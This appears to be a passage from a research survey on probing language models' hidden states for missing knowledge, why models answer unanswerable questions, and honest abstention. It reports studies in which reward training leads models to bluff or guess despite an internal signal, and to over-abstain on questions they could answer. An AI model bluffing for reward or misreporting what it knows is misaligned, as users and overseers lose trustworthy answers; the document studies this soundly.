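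Associated errors resembled correct answers throughout the model. At layer 25 of Llama's 32, the hidden states at the end of the prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers, about 0.2 among associated errors, and about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Information about a well-known person shifts each hidden state in a different direction, while the states for people the model knows little about stay similar because they mostly reflect the wording that all the prompts share. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers follows from the labelling, since the researchers labelled errors as associated when they depended strongly on the person's name.

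The next table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, as AUROC.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
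| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A pooled score would hide the weakness on associated errors. If a single probe achieved both of Llama's last-token scores, 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones, its pooled AUROC would be about 0.89 (0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69), because associated errors make up only 16% of Llama's errors. Their share is larger for more famous people. Among the people with the fewest page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that detectors miss.

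Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had originally answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

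### Wrong values and empty cells

These results are strong evidence against using such probes as general detectors of falsehood, but weaker evidence against the idea that models register missing information. An associated error is like a database cell that holds the wrong value, while an unassociated error is like an empty cell that the model fills with a guess. A marker for missing values should flag only the empty cell. The scores above 0.9 for unassociated errors are what one would expect if the model registered that recall had failed.

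Page views alone reached 0.87 for Llama, so most of the probe's success could come from the familiarity of the name. Familiarity also explains much of the separation between famous and invented people.

The last-token probe can detect some associated errors. Its score of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, while the probability of the answer did no better than guessing. So the hidden state holds some information about correctness that this probability lacks, though far too little to rely on. Both models are small base models, and a larger model or a different probe might do better.

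Every question in the study had an answer in Wikidata, so none tested the "no value" case. But when GPT-3 named Turing's mother as his wife, it probably made an associated error. If so, questions about the spouses of famous unmarried people are among those where these detectors are least useful.

### Comparing a probe with the model's output

In the usual experiment, a model writes an answer, researchers mark it right or wrong, and a probe learns to predict the mark. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran this experiment on models writing the conclusions of logical arguments. They also trained a classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For a 4-billion-parameter model, these features predicted strict correctness on new problems with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe.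 The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so the errors were visible in the answers. When predictions were made before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, still beat every probe.

Careless marking can also create a signal for a probe to detect. When the researchers marked answers by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, but two stronger language models applying a strict standard accepted only 5.5%. Keyword matching depends on how an answer is worded, so a probe that tracks only wording can predict the marks.

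This criticism applies less to short factual answers. "Chicago" and "Honolulu" are equally complete and about equally long, so the ten features would hardly help. For such answers, the simple baselines a probe should outperform are page views and the probability of the answer, so Cheang and colleagues' comparison with both is useful.

To remove clues from the visible answer, Villuri and colleagues then asked models only to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They used 1,200 conclusions from 30 argument structures, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change of meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200. Yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even in argument structures it hadn't been trained on.

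This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was already present in the model's output scores. The margin between the two possible answers is

*m* = *z*(YES) − *z*(NO)

and the model says YES whenever *m* is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two spoiled ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model says YES four times, although the margin ranks the conclusions perfectly. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 3.5 makes every answer correct. Something similar happened in Qwen3 0.6B, whose margins were all positive.

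| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a new cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The researchers fitted each new cut-off on other argument structures. Showing the smallest model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as using a new cut-off. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the original cut-off to almost exactly on it, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's for a different reason. It gave 113 replies that contained neither YES nor NO.

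Only the probe's advantage over the margin required access to hidden states. This advantage was 0.076 in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the others. It was larger in a second task, in which the model checks a claim about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. With two or three moves, Qwen3 0.6B could partly work out the answer, and the probe scored 0.704 against 0.587 for the margin. With four to six moves, both were close to chance. Access to hidden states was therefore most useful when the model had partly worked out the answer but its output scores reflected little of this.

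Comparing the probe with the margin distinguishes three explanations for a bad answer. If the margin ranks cases well, the cut-off is badly placed. If the probe succeeds but the margin is near chance, the hidden state contains information that doesn't reach the output. If both are near chance, there is no linear signal to recover. This comparison covers only logical puzzles in models of at most 8 billion parameters, and recalling a fact may work differently.

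Even on the YES-or-NO test, a probe scored 0.817 with the premises deleted, because negating a sentence often makes it implausible in itself. When the conclusion was instead made wrong by swapping who did what, using exactly the same words, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Only the swapped items are a good test of whether the model compared the conclusion with the premises.

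### A third class besides true and false

A probe that sorts statements into true and false makes a closed-world assumption, because its two probabilities add up to one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may have good support for neither a statement nor its negation. If *K* is the information stored in the model, *s* is a statement and *ζ* is a threshold above one half, they count the statement as

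- true if *P*(*s* | *K*) ≥ *ζ*
- false if *P*(not *s* | *K*) ≥ *ζ*
- neither if both probabilities are below *ζ*

Like "unknown" in SQL, "neither" doesn't record why the support is missing.

To create statements that were neither true nor false, the researchers made up names by recombining letter sequences from real ones. They then tested a standard mean-difference probe, which could label a statement "neither" when its score was unlike those of known true and false statements. In one Qwen model, this probe caught only 7% of the "neither" statements about word meanings. A new probe with separate detectors for true, false and neither caught almost all of them.

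The "neither" detector often worked well in early layers, while the other two worked best in later ones, around layer 17 of 28 in one Gemma model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that early layers may react to rare combinations of tokens, which again suggests that the detector responds to unfamiliarity. They left the "neither" direction out of their steering experiments, so it is unclear whether it affects what a model writes. By their definition, true statements about an obscure real town should also count as "neither" if the model has no information about the town.

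The question Cheang and colleagues asked about errors also applies to the true and false detectors. False statements such as "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" combine things that seldom appear together, so a probe could reject them for lack of association without representing truth. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" would be a harder case, because a probe for association should accept it even though it is false.

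Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same probe to compare fictional and invented things in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, the original version of their study. They trained it on sixteen models to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its judgements changed. Relabelling statements about invented things, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, changed up to 40% of judgements. Relabelling statements about familiar fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, changed at most 8.2%.

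The models stayed the same, so the experiment measures how the statements are arranged in hidden-state space. Depending on where the invented statements lie, including them may turn the boundary so far that it cuts off some true statements. Spelling could explain some of the difference, because the invented names had nearly the same letter patterns as the real ones and the fictional names did not. This might have helped the probe handle fiction separately.

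The revised version of the study added invented names that imitate the spelling of fictional ones, and it reports much smaller figures for hidden states. In the median model, the retrained probe rejected less than 2% of the true statements about cities it had previously accepted, less than 4% of those about medicine and less than 8% of those about word meanings. The order of the two groups also varied between subjects. The versions use different models and measures, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the evidence that unfamiliar statements disrupt a model's answers is now considerably stronger than the evidence that they disrupt a probe's boundary.

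### When does a model lack a fact?

Most of these studies require identifying which facts a model lacks. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing, because the model may have stored it but failed to retrieve it.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such facts among the tokens that a model ranked highly but didn't choose. Llama 3 8B's top-ranked token matched the correct answer on 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and at least one of its top five tokens matched on 57.9%. However, any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer counted as a match, so "the" would match "Netherlands".

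A second result is more persuasive. When the researchers blocked the reply "unsure", which the prompt had allowed, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Most other models gained only a few points. Some of the added correct answers may be lucky guesses, but the result shows that "unsure" sometimes replaces a correct answer.

Asking a question repeatedly is a better test of whether a model knows the answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each question from a model for *HACK*, a framework that sorts errors by knowledge and certainty. They classified a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none was. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. When they asked the questions about known facts again with a different prompt, about 4% to 14% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model, dataset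 and prompt.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Polar bear" when asked with a plain prompt for the national animal of Greenland. When the prompt began with an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The model had given the correct answer to the plain prompt, so missing information doesn't explain the error.

Simhi and colleagues also measured how certain the models were when they made such errors, for example by the probability of the first token. Between 9% and 43% of errors on known facts came with high certainty. A detector that relies on low confidence would miss these, and a probe for missing facts shouldn't be expected to find them.

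To check their labels, they steered the models towards the hidden states of correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model has stored the right answer. On one set of trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on missing facts. The difference supports the labels, but steering can't classify an individual error. It left roughly four in five errors on known facts uncorrected, and where it corrected errors on "missing" facts, the model may have stored the answer but not produced it in six attempts.

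*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a more generous test. It varies the wording of a question, the instructions and the token sampling method, without adding hints. If any variation produces the correct answer, the original error is classed as a "semantic illusion". If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the case is classed as "expressed uncertainty". If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

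The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. They have the knowledge to reject the question's false presupposition but don't use it.

The three frameworks ask different questions about the same mistake.

| Framework | Question it asks about "Arctic fox" | Result |
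|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Did the model give the right answer in all six attempts with a plain prompt? | Yes, so it is an error despite knowledge |
| Kim and colleagues | Does any wording, instruction or sampling setting produce the right answer? | Yes, so it is a semantic illusion |
| Cheang and colleagues | Does the answer depend on the word "Greenland" more than correct answers do on average? | Untested, but probably yes |

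They can also disagree. Kim and colleagues found that, for a typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered about 5 of 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 3.1 8B about 4. If a model is right one time in six, six independent attempts will all fail with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, and Simhi and colleagues' test would then classify the fact as missing.

Accepting a single success has the opposite problem, because it can count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly, at least one of 30 independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Paraphrases of one question aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but some semantic illusions are probably lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues' variations can also fail to bring out a stored fact, which is why they treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible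 knowledge.

The same study provides behavioural evidence, contrary to the sceptics, that models often register when they lack a fact. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of errors were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions also invited "I don't know", the shares were 4% and 32%. So for most questions that a model never answered correctly, it admitted uncertainty at least once when given the option. The evidence would be stronger with a count of how often the same instruction made models doubt answers they had right.

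Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Among the methods that measure uncertainty, those that read internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions. This is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding that internal signals worked best when the model had little stored information to draw on. But the two papers' categories don't match exactly. If a model has firmly stored a falsehood, it would repeat it under every wording. Kim and colleagues would class that error as a confabulation, while Cheang and colleagues would class it as an associated error.

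### Controls for a convincing study

Each of the following controls rules out a simpler explanation for a successful probe.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Train rival classifiers on the words of the question, the form of the answer and the subject's page views | The probe reads surface clues or fame |
| Compare the probe with the model's own scores for "I don't know" and for its preferred answer | The signal is already in the output, and a new cut-off would be enough |
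| Delete the passage or premises, or replace them with those of another question | The probe works without the part that decides the answer |
| Test on properties absent from the training data, and choose the layer using the training data alone | The probe has learned a template, or the researchers picked a lucky layer |
| Report associated and unassociated errors separately | Easy errors hide the failure on hard ones |
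| Include obscure real things and famous fictional ones | The probe detects unfamiliarity |
| Ask for each fact in about ten wordings and subtract the rate of lucky guesses | A stored fact counts as missing, or a guess counts as stored |
| Steer in both directions, and check that unrelated outputs hardly change | The model doesn't use the signal, or the intervention simply damages it |

The rate of lucky guesses is the hardest of these to measure. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same ten questions about a different subject. If a model outputs "Olympia" when asked for the capital of Washington State, they can count how often it also outputs "Olympia" for Oregon and Idaho. The answer is evidence of a stored fact only to the extent that the model gives it more often for Washington.

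Some studies need only some of these controls. A probe used only to decide when to search the web can rely on fame alone, if it predicts better than page views do. To claim that a model represents a fact as missing, a study also needs the controls for fame and for stored facts.

A test for "no value" could include a famous unmarried person for whom the model keeps naming a spouse. If a probe detects "no value" both for people the model correctly calls single and for this person, the model has the information that the person is unmarried but fails to use it. If the probe doesn't respond to this person, the model may have stored a false marriage, leaving no missing value to detect.

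## Why do models answer questions they internally register as unanswerable?

If a model's hidden states contain the information that someone never married, and the model names a spouse anyway, missing knowledge can't explain the answer. Researchers have mostly studied this failure with maths problems, because deleting a number or adding a contradiction makes a problem verifiably unanswerable. Their explanations involve both what happens inside the model as it answers and how developers train and grade it.

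### Probes for solvability and for saying so

One altered problem is to count the licence plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, with the added condition that "the two letters must be the same". Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. While it wrote its answer, one probe on its hidden states indicated that the problem was unsolvable, and another indicated that the model was treating it as solvable.

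*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested seven open models on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, and sampled the hidden states at 20 evenly spaced tokens of each response. Two probes were trained on these states: a knowledge probe to predict whether the problem was solvable, and a verbalization probe to predict whether the response treated it as solvable. A larger language model supplied the labels for the verbalization probe, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 100.

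| Model | Knowledge probe (AUROC) | Verbalization probe (AUROC) | Cosine between them | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 75° |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 70° |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 62° |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning) | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 60° |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 50° |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 52° |
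| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 68° |

The two directions overlap in every model but are clearly different. This fits Du and Hu's finding that the directions for impossibility and refusal are nearly separate.

The probes show less than their names suggest. The knowledge probe's labels describe the problems rather than what the model knows, and its score of 0.655 for Llama indicates a weak signal. Llama may often answer simply because it hardly registers the flaw. The verbalization probe's task is easier because many of the sampled tokens come after the model has begun to write its verdict.

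When a prompt warned that the problem was very probably unsolvable, the models abstained more. In Gemma, the warning changed only the verbalization probe's classification on 55.2% of the unsolvable problems, only the knowledge probe's on 8.4%, and both on 6.7%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that warnings mainly change a model's stated assessment of a problem, while its internal assessment stays the same. They may be right, but the design favours this result. A problem's true solvability is the same under every prompt, and the researchers pooled the prompts when they trained the probes, so training would have pushed the knowledge probe to ignore warnings.

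Steering is a better test, and its results differed between models. In Qwen3 4B, adding the two directions together made the model abstain more on unsolvable problems, but at high strengths it also raised false abstentions on solvable ones from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe already indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of these false abstentions. The same method worked in Qwen3 30B. In Gemma and Llama, however, steering changed the probes' readings but not the rate of abstention. In those two models, the directions may only reflect a decision that the model makes elsewhere.

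There is fair evidence, mainly from the Qwen models, that a model can register a flaw without acting on it. This evidence shows where the failure occurs, but not why a model would leave a useful signal unused.

### Noticing the flaw and carrying on

Reasoning models sometimes show this failure in their written thoughts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five of them on SUM, a set of competition problems that another model had made unanswerable. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" and explain why if a problem lacked information. The researchers sorted the responses into three types:

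- a correct abstention
- a hallucinated answer, such as a calculation that relies on a $9.99 handling charge the problem never mentions
- "cognitive fixation", in which the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens

| Model | Correct abstention (%) | Hallucinated answer (%) | Cognitive fixation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 |
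| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 36.9 | 25.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2 | 17.9 | 27.8 |

In every model, most failures on SUM were cases of fixation, in which the model kept repeating its reasoning without answering, often noting again that something was missing and then trying another interpretation. On UMWP, a set of easier word problems, fixation was much rarer and most failures were invented answers.

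To find out whether the models had noticed the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at natural breaks, such as the word "wait", and asked for an answer. The models could correctly abstain at such a point in more than half of the fixated cases, and in a smaller but notable share of the cases that ended in an invented answer. When asked why the question was unanswerable, they could give the right reason in a high percentage of both groups. Because asking this reveals that something is wrong, the explanations show that a model can find the missing condition when told to look, but not how often it names the condition unprompted.

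Another of their experiments avoids the leading question. Whenever a probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for a final answer, with no new hint. Fixation fell in all five models. Extra abstentions accounted for 47% to 69% of the fall, depending on the model, and extra invented answers accounted for the rest.

The probes separated answerable from unanswerable problems in SUM with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.936 when they used the full reasoning. Their accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, which could mean that the model gradually detects that something is wrong. Xiros and colleagues found instead that their knowledge signal was present early and stayed fairly flat. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues averaged the probe's readings over all the tokens so far, and an average of more readings is more reliable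 even if the signal never grows. Their probe could also have picked up doubts that the model had already written down.

The word "knowingly" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for many of the cases. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the model often considers the right conclusion but doesn't settle on it. When interrupted, models that went on to fail produced "I don't know" less often and with lower probability than models that went on to abstain. Adding a reminder when the probe fired raised the share of "I don't know" replies in R1-Distill-Qwen 7B from 24.5% to 80.6%. Since a reminder can have this effect, the signal seems more likely to be outweighed by other pressures than cut off from the output.

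### How grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces those pressures to how developers train and test models. Its argument has two parts, and only the second applies to questions that a model registers as unanswerable.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it has rarely or never seen. Under certain simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This explains errors that arise because a model can't tell true answers from false ones, but not why a model would ignore a signal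 that it does have.

The second part concerns what happens afterwards. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is correct. The expected scores are:

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

abstain: 0

Guessing therefore beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, however small it is. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score of a guess becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if

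*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence level *t*, one sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The right-hand side is then exactly *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2, which the later version corrects. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and no penalty for errors creates the same incentive.

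Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so models keep guessing when unsure, as students do in exams.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised paper in *Nature*, shows how the incentive works on four leading models of late 2025. The researchers used a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Together these scores imply that the share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, yet a developer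 who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

### Does the argument cover unanswerable questions?

Although benchmarks measure models rather than train them, Kalai and colleagues argue that they still affect training because developers optimise for scores at every stage. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that the incentive to guess exists. It doesn't show how much of any model's guessing that incentive caused.

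*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even as models improve or search the web, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. The summary also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

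Stating the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem either. When the prompt explained the scoring, all four models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose. But in the tests equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They still overestimated their chances of being correct. In such cases, the failure lies partly in the model's estimate of *p*, which changing the penalty alone won't correct.

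The most important objection here is that the proof assumes every question has a correct answer other than abstaining. If a problem has no solution, *p* is zero for every answer, so guessing and abstaining both score zero and right-or-wrong grading favors neither. If the test counts "this can't be solved" as correct, abstaining scores higher than guessing.

The argument can be repaired, because a model is seldom certain that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose its internal signal corresponds to a 5% chance that the problem is solvable, and its best guess would then have a 20% chance of being right. The guess has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of being correct. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing is still worthwhile because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, the guess's expected score would be about −2.96.

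Training might also teach a model to disregard the signal for a simpler reason. If every problem in the training set has an answer, any signal that a problem is unsolvable is a false alarm. A model would lose points each time it acted on the signal and none for ignoring it.

### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement training has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small open models this way on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, including "I don't know", even though every prompt invited the model to say so if it didn't know the answer.

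After training, every model refused fewer unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. In one problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive integers, but the text no longer specifies where the run begins. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues then repeated the training, replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model refused after ordinary training and after mixed training.

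| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mix. For the others, the change in reward was enough to reverse the effect. Accuracy on solvable maths mostly fell by five points or less, although three of the four models lost seven to ten points on one small set of competition problems.

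This is the best evidence that rewards cause the behaviour, because the model and method stayed the same and only a tenth of the data changed. The two instruction-tuned models often reached their new level within about 50 training steps. That speed suggests they could already detect many of the flaws and only had to learn how to respond to them, though the experiment didn't measure hidden states.

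The results on SelfAware, which contains questions such as "where are all aliens located?", call for more caution. Song and colleagues take them as evidence that the models learned to judge the limits of their knowledge. But they tested refusals only on the unanswerable half of SelfAware, and all the answerable questions they tested were maths problems. A model that had learned to refuse anything unlike a normal maths problem could also score 99%.

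Later work has varied the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing.

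### What happens to the signal during training

Song and colleagues counted refusals, so their results can't show whether training erased the signal for unanswerable problems or only led the models to answer despite it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides evidence on this question from a related kind of bluffing.

In the main task, the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. It can answer "derivable" without a proof and receive a fixed reward *b*, even when the answer is false. It can also answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow, which earns a reward *r* if a program accepts the list. If its lists pass with probability *p*, the honest answer has an expected reward of *pr*, so bluffing has the higher expected reward when *b* > *pr*. The starting model's lists passed 77% of the time on the easier version of the task. With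 *r* = 1, bluffing therefore yields more on average when *b* is above 0.77.

The outcomes mostly matched this comparison. The model ended up bluffing on nearly everything in many of the runs where bluffing earned more reward, but in none of the runs where honesty did. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because practice made the model's lists more reliable, which raised *p* soon enough.

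On the easier version, Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a linear probe before the reinforcement training. The same probe could still predict the truth from the model's hidden states after the model had learned to bluff. Rewards can therefore change what a model says without removing the underlying information, which could explain why a probe's output and the model's answer differ. These questions all had answers, so the result may not apply to abstention.

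Their test of abstention shows that rewarding "I don't know" can also make a model abstain too often. The model answered about 70% of grade-school maths problems correctly, but when the fixed reward for abstaining was high enough, it ended up answering at most a fifth of them. It presumably gave up on many that it would almost certainly have got right. The model seems to have learned a general habit of abstaining from its average accuracy, instead of weighing its probability *p* of being right on each question as an ideal test-taker would.

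### Which explanations compete?

Most of these explanations can be true together. Right-or-wrong rewards explain why training would weaken the link between an internal sign that a question is unanswerable and abstention. Inside the model, that weakened link might appear as one direction for whether a problem is solvable and a separate one for saying so. The same conflict would appear in the text of a reasoning model that repeatedly expresses doubt about a problem and then answers it. The hallucination tax experiment tests the grading argument, so its result is evidence for that argument rather than a separate explanation.

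Reinforcement training can't be the origin of the problem, though, because Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered most of the unanswerable UMWP problems before Song and colleagues trained it. Pretraining alone produces models that follow a question with an answer, since text usually does. Chat training can add a tendency to decline, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but apparently didn't in Bielik. Rewarding correct answers then weakens any such tendency.

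Researchers disagree over whether the internal signal that a question is unanswerable fails to reach the output or reaches it but is outweighed there. Comparing a probe with the model's own score for "I don't know" could distinguish the two, as Villuri and colleagues' comparison did for YES and NO. Reminders and warnings work, which fits the second account better. Steering failed in Gemma and Llama, which fits neither account very well and suggests that the probes there had not found the signal the model uses.

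Repeating Song and colleagues' experiment with two extra measurements would help show whether training only moved the cut-off or broke the link between the signal and the answer. Researchers could fit a probe before training, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, and record its accuracy and the model's score for "I don't know" before and after training. If the original probe failed after training, fitting a new one could show whether the signal had moved or disappeared.

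Some wrong answers need none of these explanations because the model never registers a problem, as when Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. Grading could also lead a model to answer a question about Alan Turing's spouse wrongly, even if it has stored the fact that he never married. Most collections of factual questions are written around answers that exist, so "nobody" is rarely correct and training on them rarely reinforces that answer. Training one copy of a model on a mix like that of the LM-KBC task, which includes empty answers, and another only on questions that have answers would show how much of the "no value" problem comes from the choice of questions.

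## What does honest abstention require, and can models be trained to do it?

An honest reply should leave the listener with true beliefs about both the world and the speaker. Most researchers who reward models for abstaining accept "I don't know" for every question that lacks an ordinary answer, but that reply meets this standard for only some of those questions.

| Case | Question | Best reply | Typical failure |
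|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown value | Where was the obscure parish clerk born? | "I don't know", plus anything more general that the model does know | Naming a plausible village |
| No value | Who, if anyone, was Alan Turing's spouse? | "Nobody. He never married." | Naming a woman, or saying "I don't know" |
| False presupposition | When did Turing's wife die? | "He didn't have a wife." | Giving a date |
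| Inapplicable property | What is the capital city of Albert Einstein? | "People don't have capital cities. Did you mean his birthplace?" | Answering a related question as if it were the one asked |
| Nonexistent entity | Where was the basketball player Wilson Brown born? | "I don't recognise a player of that name." | Inventing a birthplace |
| Known unknown | Which country will win the 2050 World Cup? | "Nobody knows yet." | Picking a favourite, or implying that somebody else knows |
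| Information missing from the input | According to this passage, when did Anna's bakery close? | "The passage doesn't say. Do you have another source?" | Making up a year |

The two questions about Turing depend on the same fact but need different replies. "Nobody" directly answers a question that allows for that answer, but a question about his wife's death wrongly assumes he had a wife, so the reply must correct that first. The reply about Wilson Brown is deliberately weaker than "there is no such player" because models can rarely tell an invented person from an obscure one.

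The choice between answering "nobody knows" and asking the user for clarification can depend on whether more detail would make the question answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues use this test to separate two of their scenarios. More detail from the user could make a question with incomplete context answerable, but not one whose answer is unknown.

The best reply also depends on what the model has learned. If it has no information about whether the parish clerk married, the honest answer to a question about his wife is "I don't know whether he had one". This answer corresponds to a "no information" null and differs from both "I don't know her name" and "he never married".

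### Claiming ignorance can be a false report

"I don't know" is a claim about the speaker, so it can be false. If a model has stored the fact that Turing never married and can retrieve it, the model misreports its own information when it says it doesn't know who his spouse was. Such a misreport can do harm, because a doctor who asks about a patient's drug allergies will act differently on "none" than on "unknown".

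The same applies to ordinary facts. A model that would get a question right nine times out of ten, but declines it because training has made declining safe, gives a misleading picture of what it can do. Tests that score only unanswerable questions can't detect this, because declining is always the correct response to them.

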